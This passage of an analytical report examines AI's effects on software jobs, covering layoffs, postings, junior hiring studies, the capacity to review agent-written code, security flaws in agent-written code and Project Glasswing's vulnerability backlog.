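- Intuit announced 3,000 job cuts in May, alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Press reports connected the two, but the chief executive said the cuts had nothing to do with AI and were aimed at excess layers of management.

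Narayanan and Kapoor say they found the same pattern, which they call "AI washing", in every story of AI-driven software layoffs they examined. In one survey they cite, 59 percent of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than citing financial trouble.

These cases show that a chief executive's explanation is poor evidence that AI replaced anyone, but AI may still have played a part. A company that needs to save money may cut more jobs if its managers believe AI agents will help the remaining staff keep up. Block's managers could have believed this even if the data scientist was right.

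Federal law requires companies to give notice of large layoffs, and in March 2025 New York became the first state to add a checkbox to the notice for layoffs caused by AI. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none checked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee maker Nespresso had checked it, for 46 layoffs, or 0.2 percent of the total of about 25,000.

That figure is probably too low. A company can impress investors by talking about AI, but gains nothing by ticking a box on a state form. The notices also cover only large layoffs, and employers who need fewer developers can stop replacing those who leave. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firing experienced people requires severance pay and loses their knowledge of the company's systems, while normal turnover achieves the same reduction within a few years. Consistent with this, Raymond and Dillon found that firms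 adopting Copilot hired less without an immediate fall in headcount.

### Job postings to late 2026

Employer demand for developers began to recover in 2025. In *AI and Job Postings* (July 2026), Indeed Hiring Lab reports that US software postings had risen almost 15 percent since Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, while postings for all jobs had fallen 7 percent. Between 2022 and 2026, the occupations most exposed to AI generally lost the most postings, but in the final year they generally gained the most. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software postings.

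The recovery started from a low base. Software postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while overall postings had returned to theirs. The recovery is linked to Claude Code only by timing, as Indeed Hiring Lab acknowledges, and the tax deduction was restored in the same year.

Later data from technology companies are less encouraging. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses figures from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 tech companies worldwide. Engineering openings grew by 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, but by only 2.5 percent in the year to November 2026, when they were lower than in March. Since the start of 2023, engineering openings have grown by 43 percent, while openings for product managers, who decide what a product should do, have grown by 56 percent. Many product managers work on software, so counting only engineers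 leaves out part of the software workforce that seems to be doing well.

TrueUp's and Indeed's figures may differ partly because they cover different employers. Indeed's include American banks, hospitals and manufacturers, while TrueUp's cover only tech companies, but worldwide. If demand is moving from tech companies to other businesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, Indeed's index would rise while TrueUp's stalled. Alternatively, demand may have weakened everywhere since June, when Indeed's detailed figures stop.

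Openings are also an uncertain guide to hiring. Rachitsky cites data from Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes, showing that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen by 44 percent while hires have fallen by 17 percent. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find. Employers may also be advertising jobs they are not urgently trying to fill.

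The workforce can grow while hiring falls if fewer people leave. A company that hires 20 developers and loses 15 grows by five. If it later hires only 10 but loses seven, it still grows by three. Workers have become more reluctant to change jobs. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of workers quitting fell in nearly every US industry between May 2022 and May 2026. This probably explains much of why the number of developers reached a record despite so little hiring.

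Figures for the US labour market as a whole, which don't isolate software jobs, were mixed in late 2026. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the share of US jobs that were vacant reached 4.6 percent in October, the highest since May 2024, led by finance and professional services. In November employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, though unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (Scripps News, 2026).

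### Other countries

Comparing countries could help separate the effects of AI from those of American causes such as the tax change, but there is less evidence on the total number of developers outside the US. The best-known foreign study is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which used Danish data. Crane and Soto summarise it as finding that AI use had little effect on workers' wages and employment. The study covers several occupations, and its data predate the coding agents that spread in 2025, so it provides little evidence of how agents have affected developers.

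Software postings also recovered outside the United States. Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of all postings had been rising in most of the large, developed economies it analysed; the exceptions were Germany and France. The rise was steadiest in English-speaking countries, where people tend to use AI more. This hints that AI may be adding to demand for developers, though these countries also share many employers and investors. Software's share can also rise because other postings fall.

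Many foreign companies send software work to India, so if AI is replacing outsourced programming, US employment figures will not include the jobs lost there. IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026) reports that Indian job postings were 8.3 percent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, but that hiring in technology occupations had weakened. The steepest reported fall was in technical support and infrastructure roles, which mostly lie outside the software workforce.

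### The official projection

The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects the profession to grow, but more slowly than it did two years earlier. In August 2026 it projected that the number of US developers would rise by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, from 1.72 million to 1.89 million, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. It had projected 17.9 percent growth in developers for 2023 to 2033. Expected growth has dropped from about 1.7 percent a year to 1 percent, roughly the rate at which Crane and Soto found coder employment has grown since ChatGPT's release.

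The bureau attributes the growth to demand for AI, robotics, connected devices and security software, and gives no reason for the lower rate. It projects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers, of which about 18,500 would be new jobs and most of the rest would replace people who retire or change occupation. An employer can leave those vacancies unfilled without laying anyone off, so the projection depends heavily on companies continuing to replace the developers they lose.

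## What has happened to the hiring of junior developers

The number of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20 percent between October 2022 and July 2025, while the profession as a whole grew. Sivan reports this figure in *Canaries in the AI-First Workplace*, citing *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study of payroll records. The pattern still held in July 2026, when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* showed a large decline among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines among those slightly older, and growth among the rest.

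Employers often cut junior hiring in ordinary downturns, so the drop alone doesn't show that AI caused it. To look for AI's effect, the payroll study compares occupations, and Raymond and Dillon compare firms.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It covers between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could do or speed up. Developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and customer service representatives.

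Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left employment in the exposed groups 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap comes from hiring. Hiring rates for young workers fell further in exposed jobs than in the least exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs also fell, by at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

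The 19 percent figure covers call centres and accounts departments as well as software teams, and the results barely change when computer occupations are excluded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that neither the end of the technology boom nor the 2022 tax change explains the overall pattern. But the overall pattern doesn't explain why employment fell among young developers in particular, and the end of the boom and the tax change could still account for much of their 20 percent decline.

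### Comparing workers inside the same firm

Suppose a software company that employs many young programmers stops hiring because borrowing has become expensive. Employment in exposed occupations falls, although AI had nothing to do with it. To allow for such cases, the study also compares young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month:

ln E[y] = α(firm, group) + β(firm, month) + γ(group, month)

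Here y is the number of young workers that a firm employs in one exposure group. α accounts for the firm's usual mix of jobs, and β accounts for anything that raises or lowers its employment of young workers across all groups in a given month. γ measures how much employment of young workers in each group has changed since November 2022, relative to the least exposed group.

In 2025 this method gave a 13 percent relative decline for the most exposed occupations. In the 2026 version, the decline is about 7 percent, and about 10 percent for the next most exposed group. Between the two versions, the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles. They acknowledge in a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), that the within-firm estimates have become more sensitive to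 such choices. The 7 percent decline is not statistically significant in samples restricted to firms with more young workers. The most exposed group also declined less than the next one, which is slightly awkward for the AI explanation, though the difference may be noise.

Like Crane and Soto's index, this method can't remove the effects of a shock that affects some occupations more than others, such as higher borrowing costs that delay software projects.

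### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Critics of the payroll study point out that exposed jobs were losing ground before capable AI tools existed, and the payroll data show the same decline. Early in the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. That lead peaked in mid-2020 and had disappeared by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, the most exposed occupations have fallen roughly another 17 points behind. ChatGPT therefore can't have caused the first 13 or so points of the roughly 30-point fall since the peak.

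The fall in exposed jobs has continued for more than three years after late 2022, when it should have stopped if those jobs had only been returning to normal after the pandemic. It continued even after interest rates stabilised and came down. That suggests a newer cause, but not necessarily one that began with ChatGPT. With the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks the earlier declines probably had other causes. The later date is consistent with Crane and Soto's finding that the gap among coders was widening in mid-2024.

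The study also tests several rival explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison allows for | Relative change, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 | −25 to −11 |
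| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates appear to make no difference, but the measure of sensitivity to them comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss the effect of higher rates on office work. The role of remote work is disputed. Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job postings, found that it accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring, but in the payroll data it accounts for little.

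Controlling for education halves the estimate. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, and exposure to AI made only a small difference. The payroll records fit two explanations. Graduates may be facing a problem that has little to do with AI, such as the damage the pandemic did to their schooling. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

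The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, which employ many developers, but different results for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of that difference.

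### What goes wrong when firms choose to adopt

The payroll records don't show which firms use AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) used US résumés and job postings to study firms that adopted it, and found that fewer people were entering junior roles. That matches the payroll results. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have had different hiring trends.

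Raymond and Dillon show how misleading such comparisons can be. After ChatGPT's release, technical hiring at firms that eventually bought GitHub Copilot fell by about 10 percent relative to firms that did not, while their technical headcount rose by about 7 percent. The same firms could therefore be used to argue that AI either destroys or creates jobs. Both results largely reflect the boom of 2021, when future adopters hired unusually fast. Their hiring then had further to fall, but their headcount remained higher because most of the people they had hired stayed.

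### An experiment made by contract dates

To avoid this problem, Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews, which led some firms to adopt Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

All 5,414 firms in the study were already paying GitHub to store and manage their code before it launched Copilot for companies in January 2023. Together, these large firms employ 38 percent of the US programming workforce. Their lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve a new tool before developers can use it, and they already meet for the firm's regular contract review with GitHub. Each firm had set the date of its next review before Copilot for companies went on sale. A firm with a review in February 2023 could therefore easily buy it then, while a firm with a review in November had to wait or organise a separate purchase.

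The study compares firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than those still waiting, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower. Technical hiring covers people who build, test, deploy, secure or support software. The 95 percent interval for the hiring estimate runs from almost no change to a fall of 14 percent.

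That 7.6 percent is an average over every firm that reached a review, although the review changed the adoption decision of only about one firm in five. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, those firms must account for the whole drop. Raymond and Dillon therefore divide the change in hiring by the change in adoption. With quarterly figures, in logarithms, this gives

−0.073 / 0.215 = −0.34

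which is a 29 percent fall in hiring at the firms whose review led them to adopt. The interval runs from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise, so the study does not rule out that Copilot left hiring unchanged. Even before the division, the quarterly drop is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the monthly one is.

The calculation would be wrong if reviews affected hiring in some other way, for example because firms also set their annual budgets around then. Several checks make this less likely:

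- Reviews that took place before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, although the researchers could follow those firms for only two quarters afterwards.
- Firms did not hire fewer accountants after a review, as they would have in a general hiring freeze.
- Technical hiring began to slip about five months after the review, which fits a gradual introduction of the tool better than a new budget.
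- Firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's salespeople had signed up the biggest customers early in the year, but allowing for size barely changed the results.

Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in departures. Technical headcount was 1.6 percent lower after a year. The fall in hiring would produce a drop of about that size, but it was too small to distinguish from zero. Firms also advertised fewer technical jobs and filled them as quickly as before, which suggests that they wanted fewer people and were not struggling to find them.

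Technical hiring at these firms fell from about 55 people a quarter in 2022 to 39 in 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10 and 51 percent of that decline to Copilot. The highest figure assumes that every adopter reacted as strongly as the firms whose review prompted them to adopt Copilot. Other causes, such as interest rates and earlier overhiring, probably account for at least half of the decline.

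Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Raymond has a Microsoft fellowship. These ties gave them records that outsiders can't check. The ties could bias the results in either direction, because Microsoft could profit from evidence that Copilot saves labour but might not welcome headlines about lost jobs for graduates.

### Junior rank and code-heavy work

Raymond and Dillon also asked which jobs the missing hires would have filled. They used a language model to estimate, from job descriptions on LinkedIn profiles, what share of each job consisted of writing, testing, explaining or debugging code. The share was 47 percent for software engineers, 36 percent for application developers, 33 percent for data engineers and 22 percent for testers. It was lower for infrastructure, security and systems engineers, and 5 percent for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products.

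The decline appeared in junior hiring for code-heavy roles. Estimates for junior hiring were negative in all four of the most code-heavy roles and positive in the other four, while hiring of experienced people followed no such pattern. Neither code-heavy roles as a whole nor junior roles as a whole lost significantly more hiring than others. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting Copilot on quarterly hiring, four quarters after the review.

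| | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

The intervals are so wide that the 40 percent figure is only a rough estimate. The finding of "no detectable change" for experienced engineers is also weak, since the data are consistent with either a large fall or a large rise. The evidence that the two groups differ is stronger. When the researchers pooled all eight roles, junior hiring fell more than experienced hiring in the code-heavy ones, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

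Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into code-heavy roles. The estimates imply that adopting it cuts this share to 52 percent. Firms also hired about 13 percent fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number of experienced posts they filled internally did not change significantly. Experienced engineers who want to change employer may therefore find fewer openings.

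The junior software engineers in the study had finished their bachelor's degrees almost five years earlier on average, so many would be too old for the youngest group in the payroll study. Both studies found that the least experienced workers lost out, but they define that group differently.

### Why helping beginners can mean hiring fewer of them

In experiments, AI tools tend to speed up novices more than experts. A firm with a limited amount of work suitable for beginners then needs fewer of them, even though getting more output from each for the same pay might seem a reason to hire more.

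Suppose a coding assistant makes a firm's junior developers 40 percent faster and its senior developers 10 percent faster, and the firm takes on 15 percent more work of both kinds. It then needs about 82 percent as many juniors as before (1.15/1.4) and about 105 percent as many seniors (1.15/1.1). The firm needs fewer juniors because their speed increased more than their workload, and it would need more of them only if junior work grew by over 40 percent.

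Senior engineers can also give Copilot the small, well-defined tasks that juniors used to do. Their own coding is harder to separate from the rest of their work, so a tool that writes code replaces less of their job. They may also spend the time they save checking what the tool wrote, which would help explain why firms did not cut experienced hiring in the same way.

This reasoning also explains the difference between juniors. A junior systems engineer spends little time writing code, so Copilot automates little of that job.

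Raymond and Dillon's data can't show how much each mechanism contributed. Employers also seem to be changing the junior jobs they still offer. Wang and colleagues found that firms across the US economy adjusted their senior job postings to AI mainly by changing which jobs they advertised. For junior postings, they also rewrote the tasks within the jobs.

### Where beginners may still be getting hired

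Some of the people large firms turned away have probably found technical work elsewhere. Raymond and Dillon estimate that junior hiring in less code-heavy roles rose after adoption, though not by enough to rule out chance. A computer science graduate who would once have joined a software team may now start in infrastructure or security.

Others may have gone to smaller employers, which both studies largely leave out. Few firms in the payroll sample have under ten employees, and a company founded in 2023 can't be in a panel that requires records from 2021. Americans are starting businesses at a much higher rate than before the pandemic, and cheaper software may let some of them hire their first developer. But the new businesses most likely to hire young programmers are technology start-ups, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and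 more senior teams.

Schools, hospitals and government agencies may be hiring more junior staff. In the American Community Survey, young employment in these sectors grew about 25 percentage points more in the most AI-exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. This evidence is weak, because the payroll data show a small gap in the opposite direction and the survey's new weights particularly affect these sectors. Job advertisements are also slightly encouraging, because some of the recent growth in US software postings on Indeed came from roles below senior level, though most came from senior ones.

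### Fewer juniors, but not more seniors

Of the three views, a change in the workforce's make-up fits these results best. Employment fell among young developers and grew among older ones, and firms that adopted Copilot became choosier about the experienced engineers they hired. The results do not fit the simplest version of the growth view, in which juniors and seniors both gain.

The evidence on pay is less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference had shrunk by mid-2026. This could mean that junior jobs now demand more skill, as the make-up view suggests, or only that firms stopped hiring their lowest-paid beginners.

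The total number of workers can hold steady only if others make up for the missing juniors, and there was no clear sign of this at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied. If this pattern lasted, these firms would gradually have fewer technical workers and, later, fewer people with the experience to review code. Whether the whole profession also shrinks depends on how many developers other employers hire.

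The data also end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. Anthropic and Cursor released versions of their agents for large companies only later that year. Agents might replace more junior work or start to replace senior work. Firms that expected too much of AI might instead go back to hiring beginners. The payroll gap widened from 15 to 19 percent as agents spread, but it covers all exposed occupations. Raymond and Dillon's method could give a better answer, because companies also buy agents through contracts with review dates set in advance.

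## Whether reviewers can keep up with machine-written code

Firms that hire fewer junior developers will eventually have fewer experienced developers to review code, and coding agents are increasing the amount of code to review. How serious this problem is depends partly on what review is meant to achieve.

The obvious purpose of code review is to find faults. For example, a second developer may notice that an online shop's new discount code still works after its expiry date. Review also means that someone besides the author understands the change and can repair the shop's checkout when the author is on holiday. It also makes the person who approved the change accountable to the company for it.

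A developer who writes a function usually understands it before anyone reviews it. Companies can't assume this when an agent writes the code, because the reviewer may be the first person who has to understand it.

### How much code a team can check

A team's oversight capacity is the amount of code that its competent members can understand, check and answer for in a given time. A crude estimate is

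oversight capacity = reviewers × hours each × lines checked per hour

Suppose a team of ten developers changes 5,000 lines of code a week, and each developer can review 200 lines an hour. Reviewing everything once takes 25 of the team's 400 working hours. Microsoft's developers reported a similar share in 2024, saying they spent about 5 percent of their week reviewing other people's code, which would be 20 hours for a team of ten.

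Agents then multiply the amount of code by 8.4, the average increase that Demirer and colleagues found for agents working beside the developer. The team now changes 42,000 lines a week, and reviewing all of them takes 210 hours. That leaves 190 hours for everything else, down from 375, so agents would have to save the team 185 hours of other work. They could do that if writing code used to take 61 percent of the week, the highest estimate in the older studies, but not if it took 11 percent, as the Microsoft developers reported. To keep review at 25 hours, the team would have to read a line about every two seconds.

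Most employers have probably seen much less than an 8.4-fold increase. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that adopting agents raised the number of lines added by 30 percent. That average includes developers who rarely use the agents their firm has bought, while the 8.4-fold figure covers only individual adopters. The table shows how many hours a week the team would need for review in each case. The review speed of 200 lines an hour is an assumption, so the table also gives results for half and double that speed.

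| Lines changed per week | 100 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour | 400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (before agents) | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 6,500 (30 percent more) | 65 | 32.5 | 16 |
| 42,000 (8.4 times as many) | 420 | 210 | 105 |

The team can manage a 30 percent increase at any of these speeds. With an 8.4-fold increase, review takes at least a quarter of the team's time, and at 100 lines an hour it takes more time than the team has.

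People also can't review code attentively for eight hours a day. Narayanan and Kapoor report that supervising agents leaves Willison mentally exhausted by 11 a.m., and say their own experience is similar. If each developer can review code attentively for two hours a day, the team can check 20,000 lines a week. That is four times what it needed to check before agents, but less than half of the 42,000 lines.

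A team can reduce the load by reading only the riskiest code closely. If 15 percent of the 42,000 lines handle payments or customer accounts, reviewing those takes 31.5 hours. But someone has to know which lines are risky, and a change to a shared date function can break the payment system without touching any payment code.

### How much code machines write

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers have to approve this code. EconoTimes also reports a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. That figure is lower than Google's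 even though it includes code that people wrote with AI's help.

Researchers can use public repositories to check what companies and developers report about themselves. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as instruction files or commits that list an agent as co-author. They estimate that between 22 and 29 percent of the projects had used agents by late February 2026. A project counts whether an agent wrote one line or nearly all of its code, so the estimate doesn't show how much code agents wrote.

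Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories, with data up to April 2026, and found agents making over 320,000 commits a month. The true number is higher because many agents leave no trace in commits. Claude Code often does leave one, but searching for its own account found only 3.3 percent of the commits that several methods found together. Counting pull requests misses 79 percent of the Claude Code adopters that show up in commits, while counting commits misses nearly everyone who uses OpenAI's Codex.

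These gaps affect oversight as well as statistics. A company can't reliably give machine-written code extra scrutiny if it doesn't know which code that is, especially in the open-source components it takes from elsewhere.

Agents also write a lot of code that nobody keeps. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, logged with the developers' consent. Agents wrote about 55 percent of the lines these developers committed. But only 59 percent of the code that agents produced reached a commit, and developers deleted most of the rest. In the first release of the data, from April 2026, only 44 percent of agents' code reached a commit. Agents may have improved since then, or the newer participants may use them differently.

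Committed code still has to be merged into the main program. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) examined 9,428 agent-written pull requests in 489 popular Python projects and found that people had merged 77 percent of them. The rate was 90 percent for Codex and 38 percent for Cognition's Devin. These rates are a poor way to rank the agents, because with some tools a developer may discard bad work before it becomes a pull request.

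### How people review agents' pull requests

Most of the agents' pull requests that open-source projects accepted in 2025 had no written review. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) studied 9,427 closed pull requests by agents, using data up to August 2025. People merged 6,819 of them, and only 1,501 of those, or 22 percent, had any review comments. Some of these comments were trivial or came from bots. Of the 9,403 comments on the merged pull requests, 2,735 were left after the researchers removed those, along with comments in other languages and comments by people outside the study.

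Developers merged about 74 percent of the agents' pull requests without changes. Some also merged them without running the project's automated checks, which was more common among occasional contributors than among a project's main developers.

A missing comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong may approve it without commenting, and a developer who watched the agent work may already know what it did. The study also covers only agents' pull requests, so it can't show whether people's work gets more attention.

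Code review inside companies seems to have become more demanding. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, the number of pull requests rose by 23 percent, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Total review time may therefore grow faster than the amount of code.

The extra code did not clearly lead to more finished work. Chen and Stratton counted completed tasks and projects in the firms' planning software and found small increases that could be due to chance. Their results rule out a gain of more than 12 percent from agents, and they think review held output back. The data give no sign that firms hired more engineers to handle the reviewing. The number of engineers did not change significantly, although the estimate is too rough to exclude a fall of up to 13.8 percent.

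Companies may review more closely than open-source projects because they have paying customers and more to lose. The two studies also cover different periods. The company data run to March 2026, and by then agents were producing larger and more ambitious changes.

Larger changes are harder to review. Among the GitHub adopters in Demirer and colleagues' study, lines of code grew much faster than pull requests, so each pull request may have contained about five times as many lines. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help are larger than those people make alone. A reviewer can check a 50-line change to the discount rules against the specification, but a 250-line change that also rearranges the checkout takes more than five times the effort if the reviewer has to work out how its parts affect one another.

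Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45 percent of whom said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 14 percent said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies think they are short of reviewers.

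Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. This may catch faults, but it doesn't give the company a person who understands the code.

There is also evidence that the code that passes review is no worse than before. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people and traced which ones had introduced bugs. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is a serious objection to the idea that light review is already filling open-source projects with faulty code. But the agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined tasks, and the data end in November 2025, so the result is less reassuring for teams that now give agents harder work, such as redesigning a payment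 system.

### Security flaws in agent-written code

SWE-chat gives a less favourable picture of security. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that looks for insecure patterns in code, on projects before and after each commit and counted the new problems it flagged. They call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99 percent of the committed lines, regardless of whether anyone read them.

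| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | New security problems per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 25% | 0.12 |
| Person and agent | 34% | 0.15 |
| Agent, at least 99 percent | 41% | 0.47 |

The rate for vibe coding is about 3.8 times the rate for people working alone, down from nine times in the April release. The drop could come from better agents or from a broader sample, which grew from 205 to 707 projects between the two releases. Either way, the estimate is not stable, because it fell by more than half in five months.

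It is also unclear how much of the difference the agents cause. Semgrep can flag code that no attacker could exploit. People may hand whole sessions to agents for different kinds of programs, such as new web applications, which have more places for these problems to occur.

The amount of code matters at least as much as the rate. The team in the earlier example would introduce about 0.6 flagged problems a week if people wrote all of its 5,000 lines. If it produced 42,000 lines, it would introduce 5 a week at the same rate and about 20 at the vibe-coding rate. So even if agents wrote code as secure as people's, reviewers would have about eight times as many problems to find.

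Developers in the SWE-chat sessions supervised their agents. In sessions with Claude Code, they interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, and they objected about as often when vibe coding as at other times. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, so catching problems depends mainly on how closely the developer is watching.

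Vibe coding rose from under 20 percent of these developers' sessions in February 2026 to more than half in recent months. They kept 65 percent of the agent's code when vibe coding, compared with 56 percent when they shared the writing with the agent. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean the agents did better work or that people examined it less.

The sample has limits besides its reliance on volunteers. About 16 percent of the sessions come from a project run by the company that makes the logging tool. The sample also omits sessions that developers abandon without committing anything, which makes agents look more successful than they are.

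### When finding faults outruns fixing them

AI can also produce more security reports than people can handle. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in widely used software. The project shows how a machine's output can grow much faster than the number of people who must check and act on it, though it is not a test of machine-written code, because much of the software predates coding agents.

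The table gives figures that Anthropic (2026) published for open-source software on November 2.

| | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The numbers drop sharply at review and patching, the two steps that people have to do. Outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates, and maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

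Critics think the results are worse than this. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

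The ledger probably understates the number of fixes. Anthropic's total is almost three times as high, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, concludes that VulnCheck's criticism is only partly right. It adds that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software.

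Even by Anthropic's count, the backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. By May 22 the company had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November the share patched had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number unpatched had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Maintainers fixed about 23 a week over that period, and at that pace the existing backlog would take nearly four years to clear even if no new reports arrived.

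Fixes take time to write and release, so the pace could pick up. Some of the backlog may also disappear without a fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total fell from October to November because the company stopped counting many duplicate reports. Many of the remaining flaws may never cause harm. Of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two.

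### The work that falls on maintainers

Maintainers have to read every security report, including the wrong ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said in November that Anthropic had sent the project 45 reports. By VulnCheck's count, curl had rejected 19 of the 34 public reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and still had nine to assess. If each report takes two hours to assess, all 45 would take one person more than two working weeks.

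This record looks very different from the outside firms' finding that 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed were real. The firms count a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers would decide not to fix it. More importantly, 63 percent of the reports that maintainers received came directly from Anthropic, without the firms checking them first. Some maintainers had asked to see everything, but the practice still moves the work of checking from paid security firms to the projects.

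Better AI reduces some of this burden but adds to it in other ways. Anthropic says maintainers used to receive mostly worthless AI-written reports and now receive high-quality ones. A maintainer can dismiss a worthless report quickly, but a good one describes a real flaw, and somebody has to write, test and release a fix. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches.

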